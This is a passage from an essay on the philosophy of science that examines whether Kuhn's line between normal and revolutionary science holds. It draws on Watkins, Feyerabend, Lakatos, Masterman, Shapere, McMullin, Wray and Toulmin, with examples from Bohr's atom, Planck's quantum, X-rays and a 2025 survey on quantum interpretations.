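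Kuhn's answer about astronomers is plausible, but the crisis he describes in mechanics was extremely long. In 1962 he had said that breakdown typically comes no more than a decade or two before the new theory, and had made an exception only for Copernicus. He also said that the accuracy of Kepler's Rudolphine tables was a major reason astronomers converted to Copernicanism. Kepler published these tables in 1627, sixty years before the *Principia*.

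People did excellent work in mechanics during those sixty years, and Kuhn described some of it as normal science. Later in the same reply to his critics, he gave the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens as an example. Galileo had found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb another to the same height, and he treated a small weight on a string in the same way. To understand the swing of a solid body, Huygens imagined it as many of Galileo's small pendulums tied together, and supposed that the ties came undone in mid-swing. Each part would then rise freely, but their common centre of gravity could climb only as high as it had started. Kuhn used this example to show how scientists solve a new puzzle by seeing its likeness to an old one, which he called an important part of normal scientific work.

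If Huygens was doing normal science, then normal science continued during the crisis in mechanics. Kuhn can therefore maintain that a crisis preceded Newton's revolution only if he accepts that normal science and crisis overlapped for about half a century.

### How much anomaly is too much

The dispute over Kepler would be easier to settle if Kuhn had said how badly a theory must do before it counts as having broken down. He told the colloquium that scientists had replaced many theories before they failed a test, but that none of Popper's examples was replaced before it "had ceased adequately to support a puzzle-solving tradition". Watkins answered that Popper required theories to be testable but did not require them to fail before scientists replaced them. He also objected that "adequately" is vague, because nobody can tell before a revolution how much anomaly is too much.

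If the revolution were the only evidence of a breakdown, Kuhn's generalisation could never turn out false. Kuhn had seen this danger of circularity in 1962, and claimed that historians can identify a breakdown from the symptoms of extraordinary research, whether or not a revolution follows. He also gave examples of what makes an anomaly pressing. The failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether called the fundamentals of physics into question for anyone who accepted Maxwell's theory, while the errors of Ptolemaic astronomy mattered in practice because they affected the calendar. But he doubted there was a general rule. Newton's theory long gave the wrong speed for sound, but nobody seriously questioned it for that reason. Experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, eventually removed the discrepancy.

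Kuhn accepted the charge of vagueness but argued that it applied to Popper too. He said that "testable in principle" is a sharp idea, and that he relied on it himself. But a scientist whose result conflicts with a theory must still decide whether it refutes the theory or only casts doubt on the experiment, and Popper was no more precise than Kuhn about how to decide. Kuhn was right about this, but the vagueness was less of a problem for Popper, who did not use falsification to divide the history of a science into periods.

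Kuhn also explained why he wanted scientists to differ about how much anomaly is too much. Most judgements that a theory has broken down prove to be wrong. If all scientists made them together, nobody would be left to show that the theory could explain the anomaly after all. But some scientists must make them, or no one would look for an alternative and there would be no revolutions. The old quantum theory, which combined Max Planck's idea that energy comes in fixed amounts with classical physics, provoked such a disagreement. Einstein found its inconsistencies intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary work to resolve them. Kuhn added that a scientist need not state his threshold in advance, so long as he has one.

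This is a sensible policy for a group, but it means that a crisis has no exact beginning. Different scientists will lose confidence in a theory at different times, so its standing will decline by degrees, though the decline may still be steep. Kuhn dated the final crisis of the old quantum theory from 1922, when physicists quite suddenly came to see three problems, including the spectrum of helium, as beyond existing methods. It ended barely three years later. A historian could identify this crisis without knowing any individual's threshold for losing confidence, but a physicist in 1922 would have found it harder to recognize, because most such alarms are false.

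### The origin of Bohr's atom

Kuhn gave one example of a revolution that began with an ordinary puzzle. He used it against Lakatos, who had written a history of Bohr's research, but it also answers Watkins. In Ernest Rutherford's 1911 model, electrons circled a small nucleus, but according to the accepted theory of electromagnetism they should have radiated away their energy and fallen into the nucleus. Lakatos thought Bohr started from this conflict. Kuhn objected that physicists had faced the same difficulty with most earlier models of the atom, and that Bohr was working on a different problem.

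Bohr had set out to improve the approximations in a paper by C. G. Darwin on the energy that charged particles lose when they pass through matter. In the process he found, to his surprise, that Rutherford's atom was *mechanically* unstable and that other current models were not. He stabilised it with an ad hoc device in the style of Planck, and then noticed that the device promised to explain the repeating pattern of Mendeleev's periodic table, which he had not been looking for. At this stage his atom had no excited states (states of higher energy), and he was not trying to explain the light that atoms emit. He came to that while trying to reconcile his model with an apparently incompatible one by J. W. Nicholson. This brought him to Balmer's formula for the visible lines of hydrogen,

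1/*λ* = *R*(1/2² − 1/*n*²), with *n* = 3, 4, 5, …,

where *λ* is the wavelength and *R* a constant. In the theory that Bohr published in 1913, each line is the light that the atom gives off when its electron drops from the *n*th permitted orbit to the second.

Kuhn's history disproves the idea that only somebody already in revolt can start a revolution. But it counts against the Instant-Paradigm thesis, since Bohr reached his theory in several stages and did not know at first where they would lead. He also did not work under a single paradigm. Kuhn granted that Bohr could not have stabilised the atom as he did without knowing of the crisis that Planck's work had caused in physics. So although Bohr's puzzle came from normal science, he took part of the solution from ideas that already contradicted classical physics.

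### The premise that Kuhn can give up

Kuhn cannot abandon Incompatibility, which is part of his definition of a revolution. No-Interregnum is nearly as important to him, because he held that a scientist who rejects one paradigm without accepting another has left science. He can keep it if he distinguishes between using a paradigm and trusting it, since a scientist in a crisis may go on using a theory he no longer expects to survive. By 1969 he was saying that conversion need not happen at a definite moment. A scientist exploring an unfamiliar theory may find that he is already using it, like someone who notices he has begun to think in a foreign language.

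The premise to give up is Paradigm-Monopoly, which Kuhn had never held without exceptions. He writes in his book that scientists in a crisis "consider alternatives" before they renounce anything, and that they constantly try out speculative theories. He adds that the inventors of new paradigms are almost always very young or new to the field, so they were never strongly committed to the old one. Watkins's five theses go straight from the old paradigm to the new and leave out the crisis, when most heretical thinking takes place on Kuhn's account. Anomalies can bring on a crisis without anybody having a rival theory in mind. If all heretical thinking waited for a crisis, Kuhn could drop Paradigm-Monopoly without giving up anything else.

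Kuhn admitted that some heretical thinking does not wait for a crisis. Lavoisier, for instance, deposited a sealed note with the French Academy before Priestley had published the results that revealed how much trouble chemistry was in. Kuhn had to suppose that in such cases the thinking between the first sense of trouble and the new idea was largely unconscious. This sounds like an attempt to save the rule that heretical thinking follows a crisis, since unconscious thinking leaves no evidence.

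Einstein was a conscious revolutionary. By Kuhn's account, most physicists stopped looking for a consistent foundation after 1911 and turned to technical puzzles, work so successful that it led to fundamental discoveries at an extraordinary rate between 1913 and 1921. For more than a decade, Einstein was the only physicist of note who kept looking for that foundation. Kuhn says that Erwin Schrödinger's wave equation, one of the two original forms of quantum mechanics, would not have emerged when and as it did without Einstein's persistence.

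If Kuhn gives up Paradigm-Monopoly for cases like this, he can no longer say that the two kinds of science occupy separate periods, only that heretics are few and neglected in some years and numerous in others. The rest of the sharp divide survives, because Einstein's search was plainly a different activity from calculating spectra, and the change he helped bring about was just as much of a break despite its long preparation. Watkins's language also overstates his conclusion. He wanted to show that science is not a closed society, but his argument requires only that someone can think outside the paradigm. Physics after 1911 met that condition with one prominent dissenter, which is still some way from Popper's open society.

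## Tenacity and rival theories in everyday research

In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend argued that dissenters like Einstein are always at work, and that science owes its progress to them rather than to puzzle-solvers. On Kuhn's account, Einstein's years of solitary dissent after 1911 look like an exception. Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher, had argued with Kuhn about this at Berkeley in 1960 and 1961.

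Kuhn defended normal science partly because it leads to its own overthrow. If scientists trust one theory and try hard to fit nature into it, they will eventually find the places where it doesn't fit. They will also have reason to think that these failures come from nature and not from the prejudices of a rival school. Feyerabend replied that a theory's failures are never enough to overthrow it.

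### Why a theory needs rivals

Feyerabend agreed with Kuhn that scientists should be stubborn. Under his principle of tenacity, scientists should pick the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even if it meets considerable difficulties. He argued that theories can improve until they explain what once seemed to refute them, and that experiments can go wrong. When D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, he got a conflicting result that took physicists about twenty-five years to explain away. Tests of a theory also depend on other sciences, which may lag behind it. For example, testing Copernicus's astronomy with a telescope required assumptions about the atmosphere and how people see through lenses.

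Lakatos (1968) made a similar point in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* with an imaginary example. Suppose the radio telescopes at Jodrell Bank find satellites orbiting a distant radio star in positions that contradict the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could give up that theory, but they could equally give up the theory of radio-optics they used to calculate the positions.

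Scientists who follow the principle of tenacity keep a theory *T* in spite of contrary facts, so they cannot use those facts to reject it. Feyerabend thought that only a rival theory *T*′ could lead them to reject *T*, by making *T*'s difficulties stand out and promising to solve them. *T*′ is then the more promising theory, so under the principle of tenacity they should change to it. Anyone who wants theories to change must therefore also accept a principle of proliferation, under which scientists should develop rivals even to a theory that seems to be in perfect order.

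Kuhn had said that scientists cannot refute a theory without an alternative, and that every theory faces anomalies at every stage. Feyerabend argued that if both claims are true, scientists have no reason to wait for a crisis before developing alternatives, or to let a purely normal science begin at all.

The premise about alternatives is plausible. As Lakatos observed, Kepler's ellipses contradicted Descartes's theory that vortices carry the planets round, but only Newton's theory made people reject the vortices. However, people can lose confidence in a theory long before they reject it. On Kuhn's account, physicists began to despair of the old quantum theory in 1922, before anyone had invented quantum mechanics. A crisis can apparently start without an alternative, even though a revolution can't finish without one. Feyerabend's argument is also about what scientists ought to do. He said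 he hoped that scientists had "thought likewise", and he turned to history for evidence that they had.

### Three kinds of physics at once

According to Feyerabend, nineteenth-century physics contained at least three incompatible paradigms. The first was the mechanical approach, which explained things by matter in motion and dominated astronomy, the kinetic theory of gases and even parts of medicine. The second was thermodynamics, the theory of heat on which Mach's supporters wanted to model all of physics. The third was the electromagnetic theory of Faraday and Maxwell, which described fields and which Heinrich Hertz later freed from its mechanical models. Feyerabend placed all three in the second third of the century, which is too early for Hertz, but all three were in use by the 1880s.

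Thermodynamics conflicts with mechanics over the direction of time. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, so a cup of hot tea in a closed room cools and never regains its heat from the air. In Newton's mechanics, any motion could also run backwards. If tea and air are only moving molecules, then mechanics allows the tea to reheat.

Brownian motion eventually turned this conflict into evidence. Tiny particles suspended in a liquid jiggle without ever stopping, apparently drawing their energy from the liquid's heat, which the strict second law does not allow. Feyerabend pointed out that nobody could use this fact directly against thermodynamics, because the kinetic theory had to come in first. In 1905 Einstein derived from that theory how far a particle of radius *a* should drift in a time *t*:

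⟨*x*²⟩ = *RTt*/(3π*ηaN*),

where ⟨*x*²⟩ is the average squared displacement in one direction, *R* the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *η* the viscosity of the liquid and *N* the number of molecules in a mole. Experimenters now knew what to measure. Naturalists and physicists had been watching the motion since the 1820s without overthrowing anything.

Mechanics and electromagnetism disagreed about speed. According to Newton, an observer who chases a ray of light at speed *v* should see it move away at *c* − *v*, but Maxwell's equations contain only the one speed *c*. Most physicists assumed that the equations held exactly only for an observer at rest in the ether. To keep their form for a moving observer, H. A. Lorentz introduced a "local time",

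*t*′ = *t* − *vx*/*c*²,

which he regarded as a mathematical device. Einstein took it to be the time that the moving observer's clocks really show. Feyerabend argued that the troubles leading to special relativity could not have arisen without the tension between the two theories.

Weinstein (2025), in *Einstein, Evolution of Knowledge, and the Anthropocene*, explains that the historian Jürgen Renn calls such conflicts borderline problems. They arise where two bodies of knowledge apply to the same phenomena and give incompatible results, and Renn thinks they transform science slowly, over generations. Weinstein objects that this leaves too little room for Einstein's own decisions. Henri Poincaré knew Lorentz's transformations well enough to name them, but he still believed in the ether. Both men faced the same problem, so something else must explain why only Einstein gave up the ether.

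The quantum is Feyerabend's best example, because its discovery required all three approaches. Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues (2000), in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity*, describe how Planck worked out the way in which radiation in a heated cavity is distributed over different frequencies. He imagined the cavity as containing electric resonators. Electrodynamics gave him the density *u* of the radiation at frequency *ν* in terms of the average energy *U* of a resonator, and thermodynamics connected that energy to the temperature through the entropy *S*:

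*u* = (8π*ν*²/*c*³)*U* and d*S*/d*U* = 1/*T*.

He still needed to know how the entropy depended on the energy. In December 1900 he took over Boltzmann's relation from the kinetic theory,

*S* = *k* ln *W*,

where *k* is a constant and *W* is the number of ways of sharing out the energy among the resonators. To make the energy countable, he divided it into elements of size *hν*. Planck had started this research in 1895 because he disliked Boltzmann's statistical view of entropy, so he finished it with a method from the very approach he had hoped to avoid.

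This confirms that incompatible theories interacted, and that physics gained from it. But Planck does not fit Feyerabend's description of a critical minority who proliferate theories while everyone else solves puzzles. Darrigol concludes that Planck did not intend a sharp break with accepted physics. In another essay in the collection, Büttner, Renn and Matthias Schemmel find little evidence of a crisis between 1900 and 1906. They say the 1911 Solvay conference was the first international meeting at which physicists widely accepted the need to revise classical physics. Planck seems to have been working on a puzzle that happened to involve three theories. Proliferation means deliberately inventing a rival theory, but these theories had developed around different phenomena and turned out to conflict. Nobody had proposed electromagnetism as a replacement for thermodynamics.

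Kuhn answered this case as he had answered Popper on theories of matter, by assigning the approaches to different specialties. This is less convincing here, because Planck and Einstein got their results by ignoring the borders between specialties. Kuhn had a better answer elsewhere in the same reply, where he admitted that his book had said too little about conflicts between theories and counted removing them among the puzzles of normal science. That makes Planck a normal scientist, but Kuhn then has to accept that normal scientists may use several incompatible frameworks at once, and that a puzzle about fitting them together can turn into a revolution before anyone has noticed a crisis.

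### Two components or two periods

Feyerabend concluded that science has a normal component and a philosophical component, which exist side by side rather than alternating. The two could meet in a single piece of work, as in papers that mix conventional and unusual sources. He suspected that most scientists go on solving their old puzzles during a revolution. He thought revolutions only seem to occupy separate periods because the normal component is so large that people notice when it changes. Its resistance to change draws attention to the critics, and young people and journalists then take them up.

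With this explanation, Feyerabend concedes a good deal to Kuhn. If majority opinion changes rarely and conspicuously, a science still has quiet periods and revolutionary ones. Kuhn defined a revolution in terms of what a community accepts, and a community may accept the same theory for a century while a few members attack it. Feyerabend also kept the difference in kind, since he described the two components as separate traditions with opposite attitudes to criticism. But his argument does weaken Kuhn's claim that debates about fundamentals almost disappear in normal times.

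Feyerabend credited Lakatos with the idea that tenacity and proliferation are always present together. Lakatos analysed science in terms of research programmes. Each is a series of theories with a common hard core, which its supporters protect by adjusting their other assumptions. In the final version of his colloquium paper, he described normal science as a programme that has achieved a monopoly, which he said has happened only rarely and for relatively short periods. He added that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress".

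Whether Lakatos was right that monopolies are rare depends on how different two programmes must be to count as rivals. One of his examples was an 1881 experiment that Albert Michelson meant as a test between two theories of the ether. Augustin Fresnel had held that the earth moves through an ether at rest, and George Stokes that the earth drags the nearby ether along with it. Both believed in the ether, so Kuhn could say that they offered competing solutions to one puzzle. The wave and particle theories of light were deeper rivals, but Kuhn counted the wave theory's victory in the early nineteenth century as a revolution, and he expected such rivalry during revolutions. Lakatos needed examples of deep rivalry outside revolutions, and he asserted that such rivalry was usual without counting cases.

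### Kuhn's strategy and the hedging of bets

Kuhn insisted that his advice to hold back criticism in mature sciences was only a matter of strategy. Scientists could build alternatives around the weak points in any theory, but he thought ordinary research would show them which weak points were worth the effort.

The work of the American physicist David Bohm tested this advice. In 1952 he revived Louis de Broglie's idea that quantum particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them. Feyerabend remembered Kuhn criticising Bohm for disturbing the uniformity of quantum theory. Kuhn protested that he had shared Bohm's discontent but thought Bohm's exclusive attention to it was almost certain to fail. He had said that nobody was likely to resolve the paradoxes of quantum theory without connecting them to a concrete technical puzzle.

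Later events partly supported both Kuhn and Feyerabend. John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland who admired Bohm's theory, noticed that it required distant particles to influence each other instantly, and asked whether every theory of that kind must do so. In 1964 he proved that any theory in which particles have definite properties and only local influences must disagree with quantum mechanics about certain measurements. Experimenters later made those measurements, and the results agreed with quantum mechanics. Bell had connected the paradox to something technical, as Kuhn recommended, but he did it by working from an unpopular alternative to a very successful theory, as Feyerabend recommended.

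Kuhn's other reply was that a group is safer if its members judge theories differently, as he had already said about anomalies. One person may find a theory simple while another finds it contrived. His critics thought such differences made the choice between theories arbitrary, but Kuhn considered them an advantage. "How else", he asked, "could the group as a whole hedge its bets?" In a footnote he mentioned calculating how probable each theory was and assigning a corresponding fraction of the profession to it, but only to show how absurd that would be.

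Lakatos judged research programmes largely with hindsight. Kuhn thought his own account had an advantage because a scientific community has to decide now what to work on. Feyerabend similarly objected to Lakatos that if scientists may wait to see whether a struggling programme recovers, they can always wait a little longer.

The argument about hedging is good, but it is hard to confine to times of crisis. Suppose an accepted theory has one chance in twenty of failing within a generation, and a serious rival takes twenty years to develop. A community that wanted to hedge would have a few people working on rivals while the theory still seemed sound. Kuhn could reply that they would do better to work on puzzles until an anomaly showed them where to start. That may well be true of most scientists, but it is not a reason for all of them to wait, and Feyerabend's argument requires only a minority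 to work on rivals.

### A century of disagreement about quantum mechanics

Physicists have long disagreed about how to interpret quantum mechanics, even though their science is very productive. In *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, Gibney (2025) reported the results of a survey on the question that *Nature* conducted in 2025, a hundred years after Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics. *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, and also invited the participants in a centenary meeting on Heligoland. Just over 1,100 people replied. People who care about interpretation were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may exaggerate how many physicists hold an opinion.

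The Copenhagen interpretation was the favourite of 36% of respondents. It goes back to Bohr and Heisenberg and holds that a particle has no definite properties until someone measures them. Another 17% preferred epistemic approaches, which hold that quantum theory describes only our information. Many worlds, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, had 15%, Bohm's theory 7%, and theories of spontaneous collapse about 4%. Respondents also disagreed about the textbook experiment in which electrons pass through a screen with two slits. When asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% called the question meaningless.

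All of these physicists do the same calculations, and the interpretations broadly predict the same results, which favours Kuhn. The physicist Renato Renner concluded from the survey that many researchers use the theory without thinking much about what it means, and added that there would be no quantum computers if everyone were like him. Nearly half of the experimenters chose the Copenhagen interpretation, but only 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations did. A defender of Kuhn could therefore treat foundations as a separate specialty whose disputes the rest of physics can ignore, much as nineteenth-century chemists ignored disputes about atoms.

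The survey nevertheless contradicts the claim that scientists in a mature field stop arguing about fundamentals. They have argued about these for a century, and 86% of the respondents thought it valuable to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation. There is also no sign that one view is replacing another as older physicists retire. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the answers down by career stage and found a range of opinions in every generation.

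Feyerabend's further claim, that progress comes from the struggle between tenaciously held views, has less support. Bell's theorem supports it, but a survey of opinions cannot show how often such cases occur. Most respondents also did not hold their opinions tenaciously. Gibney reports that only 24% thought their favourite interpretation was correct, while the others considered it merely adequate or useful for some purposes.

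Unlike most of the other options, spontaneous collapse alters Schrödinger's equation and so makes different predictions. No experiment has yet confirmed any of them. If one did, the few supporters of spontaneous collapse would have had a replacement for standard quantum mechanics ready for decades, without any general crisis to prompt them. Three-quarters of the respondents expect a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics eventually, and most of them can continue their research without deciding which interpretation, if any, will survive.

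## How the ambiguity of "paradigm" blurs the boundary

Suppose physicists abandoned the Copenhagen interpretation for Bohm's theory. Their everyday calculations would stay the same, but their beliefs about what an unobserved electron is doing would change. A scientific revolution replaces a paradigm, so whether this change would be a revolution depends on what "paradigm" means. Each meaning puts the boundary between normal and revolutionary science in a different place.

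### Masterman's twenty-one senses

Margaret Masterman worked in the computer sciences at the Cambridge Language Research Unit. The organisers of the London colloquium had asked her for a paper on Kuhn, but severe hepatitis kept her from writing it in time. In hospital in Norwich, she made a subject index to his book, and her contribution to Lakatos and Musgrave's volume grew out of that index.

Margaret Masterman counted at least twenty-one senses of "paradigm", including a myth, a textbook, an analogy, a set of political institutions and an anomalous pack of cards. The number became famous, but it is somewhat inflated. In the passage she cited for "myth", Kuhn was discussing whether outdated beliefs should be called myths, and he did not use the word "paradigm". The political institutions come from a comparison he made.

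Her grouping of the senses is more useful. A metaphysical paradigm is a set of beliefs or a way of seeing the world. A sociological paradigm is a recognised scientific achievement, or the habits a community builds on it. A construct paradigm is a tool for solving puzzles, such as an instrument, a textbook or an analogy.

Masterman complained that Kuhn's philosophical critics had noticed only metaphysical paradigms because they did not take normal science seriously. She thought the existence of normal science was "crashingly obvious" to anyone who tried to do scientific research. She took the construct paradigm to be the primary sense of the word, because normal science consists of solving puzzles and nobody can solve a puzzle with a world-view alone.

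She also argued from the way new sciences begin, when scientists have no established achievement to follow. They have only some trick that works and the insight that it applies to their subject. Her best example was the genetic code. Biologists described the chemistry of the cell in terms of language, first with letters and words and later with sentences and punctuation.

Masterman's account of normal science is more practical than Kuhn's, but it makes revolutions harder to find. A new trick may start a line of research without ending another. Masterman admitted that she could tell a new research line from a whole new science only in hindsight, after several lines had converged. She also thought that psychology, the social sciences and the information sciences had too many paradigms rather than too few. Researchers in these fields solved puzzles with their own techniques while the argument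 over fundamentals continued. Masterman held that each technique's sub-field was full science by Kuhn's own criteria, even though Kuhn could have called the wider fields immature. She was certain that normal science exists, but she did not think that it requires a quiet period, or that scientists can always recognise a major change when it starts.

### Shapere's review

A word can be ambiguous without having blurred boundaries. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and the two meanings are clearly distinct. If the only problem with "paradigm" were that it had Masterman's three groups of meanings, Kuhn could have chosen one group and kept a sharp divide.

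The American philosopher Dudley Shapere made a more damaging objection in his 1964 review of Kuhn's book. He found the concept of a paradigm mysterious, vague and ambiguous, according to Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*. He argued that Kuhn had made the word cover so much that a change of paradigm differs only in degree from further articulation, Kuhn's term for working out the same paradigm in more detail. The review also stressed the relativist implications of Kuhn's ideas, and this set the context for much of the later philosophical discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

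Kuhn treated the many competing phlogiston theories of the early 1770s as versions of one paradigm. But if a paradigm includes laws, methods, instruments and standards, chemists who held different versions already disagreed about part of it, and Lavoisier merely disagreed about a larger part. Kuhn could answer that Lavoisier rejected phlogiston itself, while the other chemists kept it. That is a good reason for putting the boundary at Lavoisier's break with the theory, but it treats one belief as essential, and Kuhn gave no rule for deciding which parts of a paradigm are essential.

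### X-rays under each meaning

Roentgen's discovery of X-rays was a revolution under some of Masterman's meanings and not under others. It hardly counts as a change of world-view. Physicists already accepted visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation, and Kuhn himself asked why they did not greet X-rays as chemists greeted a new element. Chemists were still filling gaps in the periodic table, and they congratulated whoever filled one but were not surprised. Kuhn did think that X-rays contributed to the crisis that led to twentieth-century physics, but this would only make them a cause of a later revolution.

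The sociological meaning of "paradigm" gives two answers to whether the discovery of X-rays was a revolution. If a paradigm is a recognised achievement, it was not, because electromagnetic theory stood as before. If a paradigm is a set of habits, it was a revolution for people who worked with cathode rays, since they had to repeat finished work and shield familiar apparatus with lead. Kuhn (1962) compared revolutions of this size to the Balkan revolutions of the early twentieth century, which outsiders could mistake for normal development.

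Kuhn based his own case on apparatus. He argued that anyone who uses a piece of equipment in a particular way assumes that only certain things can happen, and that X-rays violated such assumptions. His best illustration is the discovery of oxygen. Priestley and Lavoisier both tested their new gas with a standard procedure for measuring the "goodness of air", in which they mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. The residue was close to what ordinary air would leave, so they took the gas for a kind of air. Priestley tried other proportions only much later, and partly by accident. When he used four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained. The standard procedure had hidden the difference between the new gas and ordinary air as effectively as a false theory could have.

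Kuhn was right that instruments can carry assumptions about nature. It is less clear that physicists replaced a construct paradigm in 1895, since they kept their cathode-ray tubes, which were now also a source of X-rays, and learned to take precautions with them.

If a change in laboratory routine is enough for a revolution, there must be many revolutions. For example, if a manufacturer announced that a popular thermometer had always read two degrees too high, many laboratories would have to repeat finished work and change their procedures. Kuhn could object that X-rays, unlike a faulty thermometer, were a new sort of phenomenon. But then the boundary depends on how new and unexpected the phenomenon is, and he had already placed discoveries on a continuum in that respect.

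### Disciplinary matrix and exemplars

In his 1969 Postscript, Kuhn called Masterman's and Shapere's criticisms particularly cogent. He attributed most of the senses of "paradigm" to inconsistencies of style. For example, he had sometimes called Newton's laws a paradigm and sometimes only part of one. Once he had removed these inconsistencies, two meanings remained, and he gave each a new name. A disciplinary matrix is everything the members of a scientific community share that explains why they communicate so easily and agree so often. An exemplar is one component of this matrix, a concrete solution to a problem, which scientists use as a model for solving others.

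Kuhn thought exemplars were the most novel and least understood part of his book. He explained their importance with Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*. Students who have memorised it still have to learn which version of it fits each situation. For a freely falling body, the law becomes

*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *s* the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length *l* at an angle *θ* to the vertical, it becomes

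*mg* sin *θ* = −*ml* d²*θ*/d*t*².

Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but couldn't solve the problems at the end. They usually succeed once they see that a problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn concluded that by solving such problems, students learn a way of seeing situations that they don't get from formulas alone. He also counted instruments as exemplars, including the calorimeter, which measures heat, and the Wheatstone bridge, which measures electrical resistance.

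He listed three other components of the matrix. Symbolic generalizations are formulas and laws that the group uses without question, such as *f* = *ma*. Models include beliefs about what exists and helpful analogies, such as treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. Values include accuracy, simplicity and consistency.

This vocabulary allows a much more exact description of the discovery of X-rays. Physicists kept their equations, values and most of their models, but changed some exemplars, the standard ways of using one type of equipment. Kuhn did not say, however, how many of the four components must change for a change to count as a revolution. If all of them must, hardly any of his examples qualify. If one is enough, X-rays qualify, but so may much ordinary research. Kuhn counted solutions published in journals as exemplars, and scientists add to these all the time. Adding a solution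 is different from replacing one, but scientists who acquire a better technique often stop using the old one.

Kuhn wrote in the Postscript that a revolution involves "a certain sort of reconstruction of group commitments", and added that it might affect fewer than twenty-five people. He came closest to saying what sort of reconstruction he meant when he compared two laws of electricity. The Joule–Lenz law,

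*H* = *RI*²,

gives the rate *H* at which a current *I* produces heat in a resistance *R*. When physicists discovered it, they already knew what the three symbols stood for. Ohm's law,

*I* = *V*/*R*,

where *V* is the voltage, was different. In Kuhn's view, it could not have been right if "current" and "resistance" had kept their old meanings, and this was why it met strenuous opposition. Scientists can often correct a law piece by piece, but they cannot correct a definition in that way. Kuhn suspected that every revolution involves abandoning generalizations that had partly served as definitions, an idea close to his later theory of kind terms.

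This criterion would make revolutions different in kind from other changes. However, it seems to exclude the discovery of X-rays, since nobody had to give up a law or redefine its terms to accept them. It also leaves some borderline cases, because Kuhn believed that a formula can be partly a law and partly a definition, in proportions that shift over time.

Kuhn later dropped the term "disciplinary matrix". Kindi reports that in his last interview he said he had messed up "paradigm", a perfectly good word, by stretching it from models to "the whole bloody tradition". Kindi thinks he was too hard on himself. On her account, scientists follow an exemplar much as courts follow a precedent, and their tradition grows out of this practice. This explains well why Kuhn used one word for both the model and the tradition, but it does not help him draw a sharp line between normal and revolutionary science,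 because a court can overrule a precedent in a day or add exceptions case by case until little of it is left.

### McMullin's three grades

By 1993 the usual complaint was that Kuhn's revolutions had too little in common, rather than that nobody knew what a paradigm was. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, sorted the revolutions by how much they changed. He called the discovery of X-rays a shallow revolution, because it changed experimental procedures and expectations but not theory or the standards for judging theories. The replacement of phlogiston by oxygen was an intermediate revolution, which gave chemists a new theory and new problems. Priestley and Lavoisier still judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, though perhaps with different weights. A deep revolution changes the criteria too. In the Copernican revolution, which McMullin dated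 from Copernicus's book of 1543 to Newton's *Principia*, Galileo's followers used measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that Aristotelians thought illegitimate. McMullin suggested that science may have needed only one revolution this deep.

McMullin noticed that one can describe a shallow revolution either as a change in a small part of a large paradigm or as a change in the whole of a very small one. The second description would preserve Kuhn's claim that a revolution changes everything together, but only by defining the paradigm so narrowly that it includes only what changed.

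McMullin's grades do not by themselves form a continuum, since changing a procedure, a theory and a standard are different sorts of change. Separately, he argued for gradation from Kuhn's own account of paradigm debates. Kuhn had said these debates are so hard to settle partly because scientists share values but apply them differently. McMullin pointed out that this is true of theory disputes in general. Palaeontologists disagreed deeply about what caused the Cretaceous extinction, and planetary scientists about the origin of the moon, without leaving normal science. He inferred that there is "a spectrum of different levels of intractability" between solving a puzzle and making a revolution.

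In *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*, Wray (2007) defends Kuhn by shortening his list of revolutions. He removes the discoveries of X-rays and Uranus, because scientists could accommodate both by adding to their existing classifications. But he argues that normal and revolutionary science still differ in more than degree, because people agree on the standards for judging a contribution in normal science but not during a revolution.

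Wray's example is the dispute between Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers. Both sides wanted accurate predictions, but they could not settle the dispute on accuracy because both theories' predictions for the position of Mars were sometimes off by about five degrees. The two sides disagreed about which problems mattered more. Copernicans could explain why Mercury and Venus never stray far from the sun. The Ptolemaic theory agreed with the accepted physics, and its supporters could point out that nobody had detected the apparent shift in the stars that a moving earth should produce.

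This is a convincing account of that dispute, but the test is difficult to apply elsewhere. If giving different weights to the same criteria counts as a failure of shared standards, then many arguments within normal science involve one. If it doesn't count, the case for a revolution in chemistry looks weak, since on McMullin's reading Priestley and Lavoisier may have differed only in those weights. Wray can still exclude ordinary disputes, because he also requires widespread disappointment with existing practice and a change in how the community classifies things. But disappointment and disagreement about standards both come in degrees, so any sharp line would have to come from the change in classification.

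## Toulmin's account of scientific change as gradual variation and selection

Stephen Toulmin (1922–2009) was an English philosopher who had studied physics before he attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures in Cambridge. He thought that changes in concepts come in degrees too. In his contribution to the London colloquium, *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* (1970), he credited Kuhn with making people face how deeply scientific ideas have sometimes changed. But he argued that Kuhn had exaggerated the point, and was now withdrawing so much of the exaggeration that his distinction would be lost too.

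Toulmin had noticed a similar exaggeration in a paper Kuhn presented in 1961, where he claimed that science needs dogma. Between 1700 and 1880, physicists took Newton's mechanics as their starting point. Toulmin saw nothing dogmatic in this, because it was a reasonable place to start and anyone could challenge it. He reserved the word "dogma" for cases such as people who, out of respect for Newton, went on believing that light consists of particles even after other theories had gained as much experimental support.

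He also thought political historians had already learned to distrust the word "revolution". They used to write "and then there was a revolution" as if that explained the change, but later found that much had survived each upheaval. Toulmin's examples were the American legal system, the French law of inheritance and the Russian practice of escorting tourists. (The French example is a poor one, since the revolutionaries abolished the privileges of eldest sons and made parents divide their property equally.) He concluded that normal and revolutionary politics differ only in degree, and that "revolution" is a label for something historians still have to explain.

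### From catastrophes to ordinary geology

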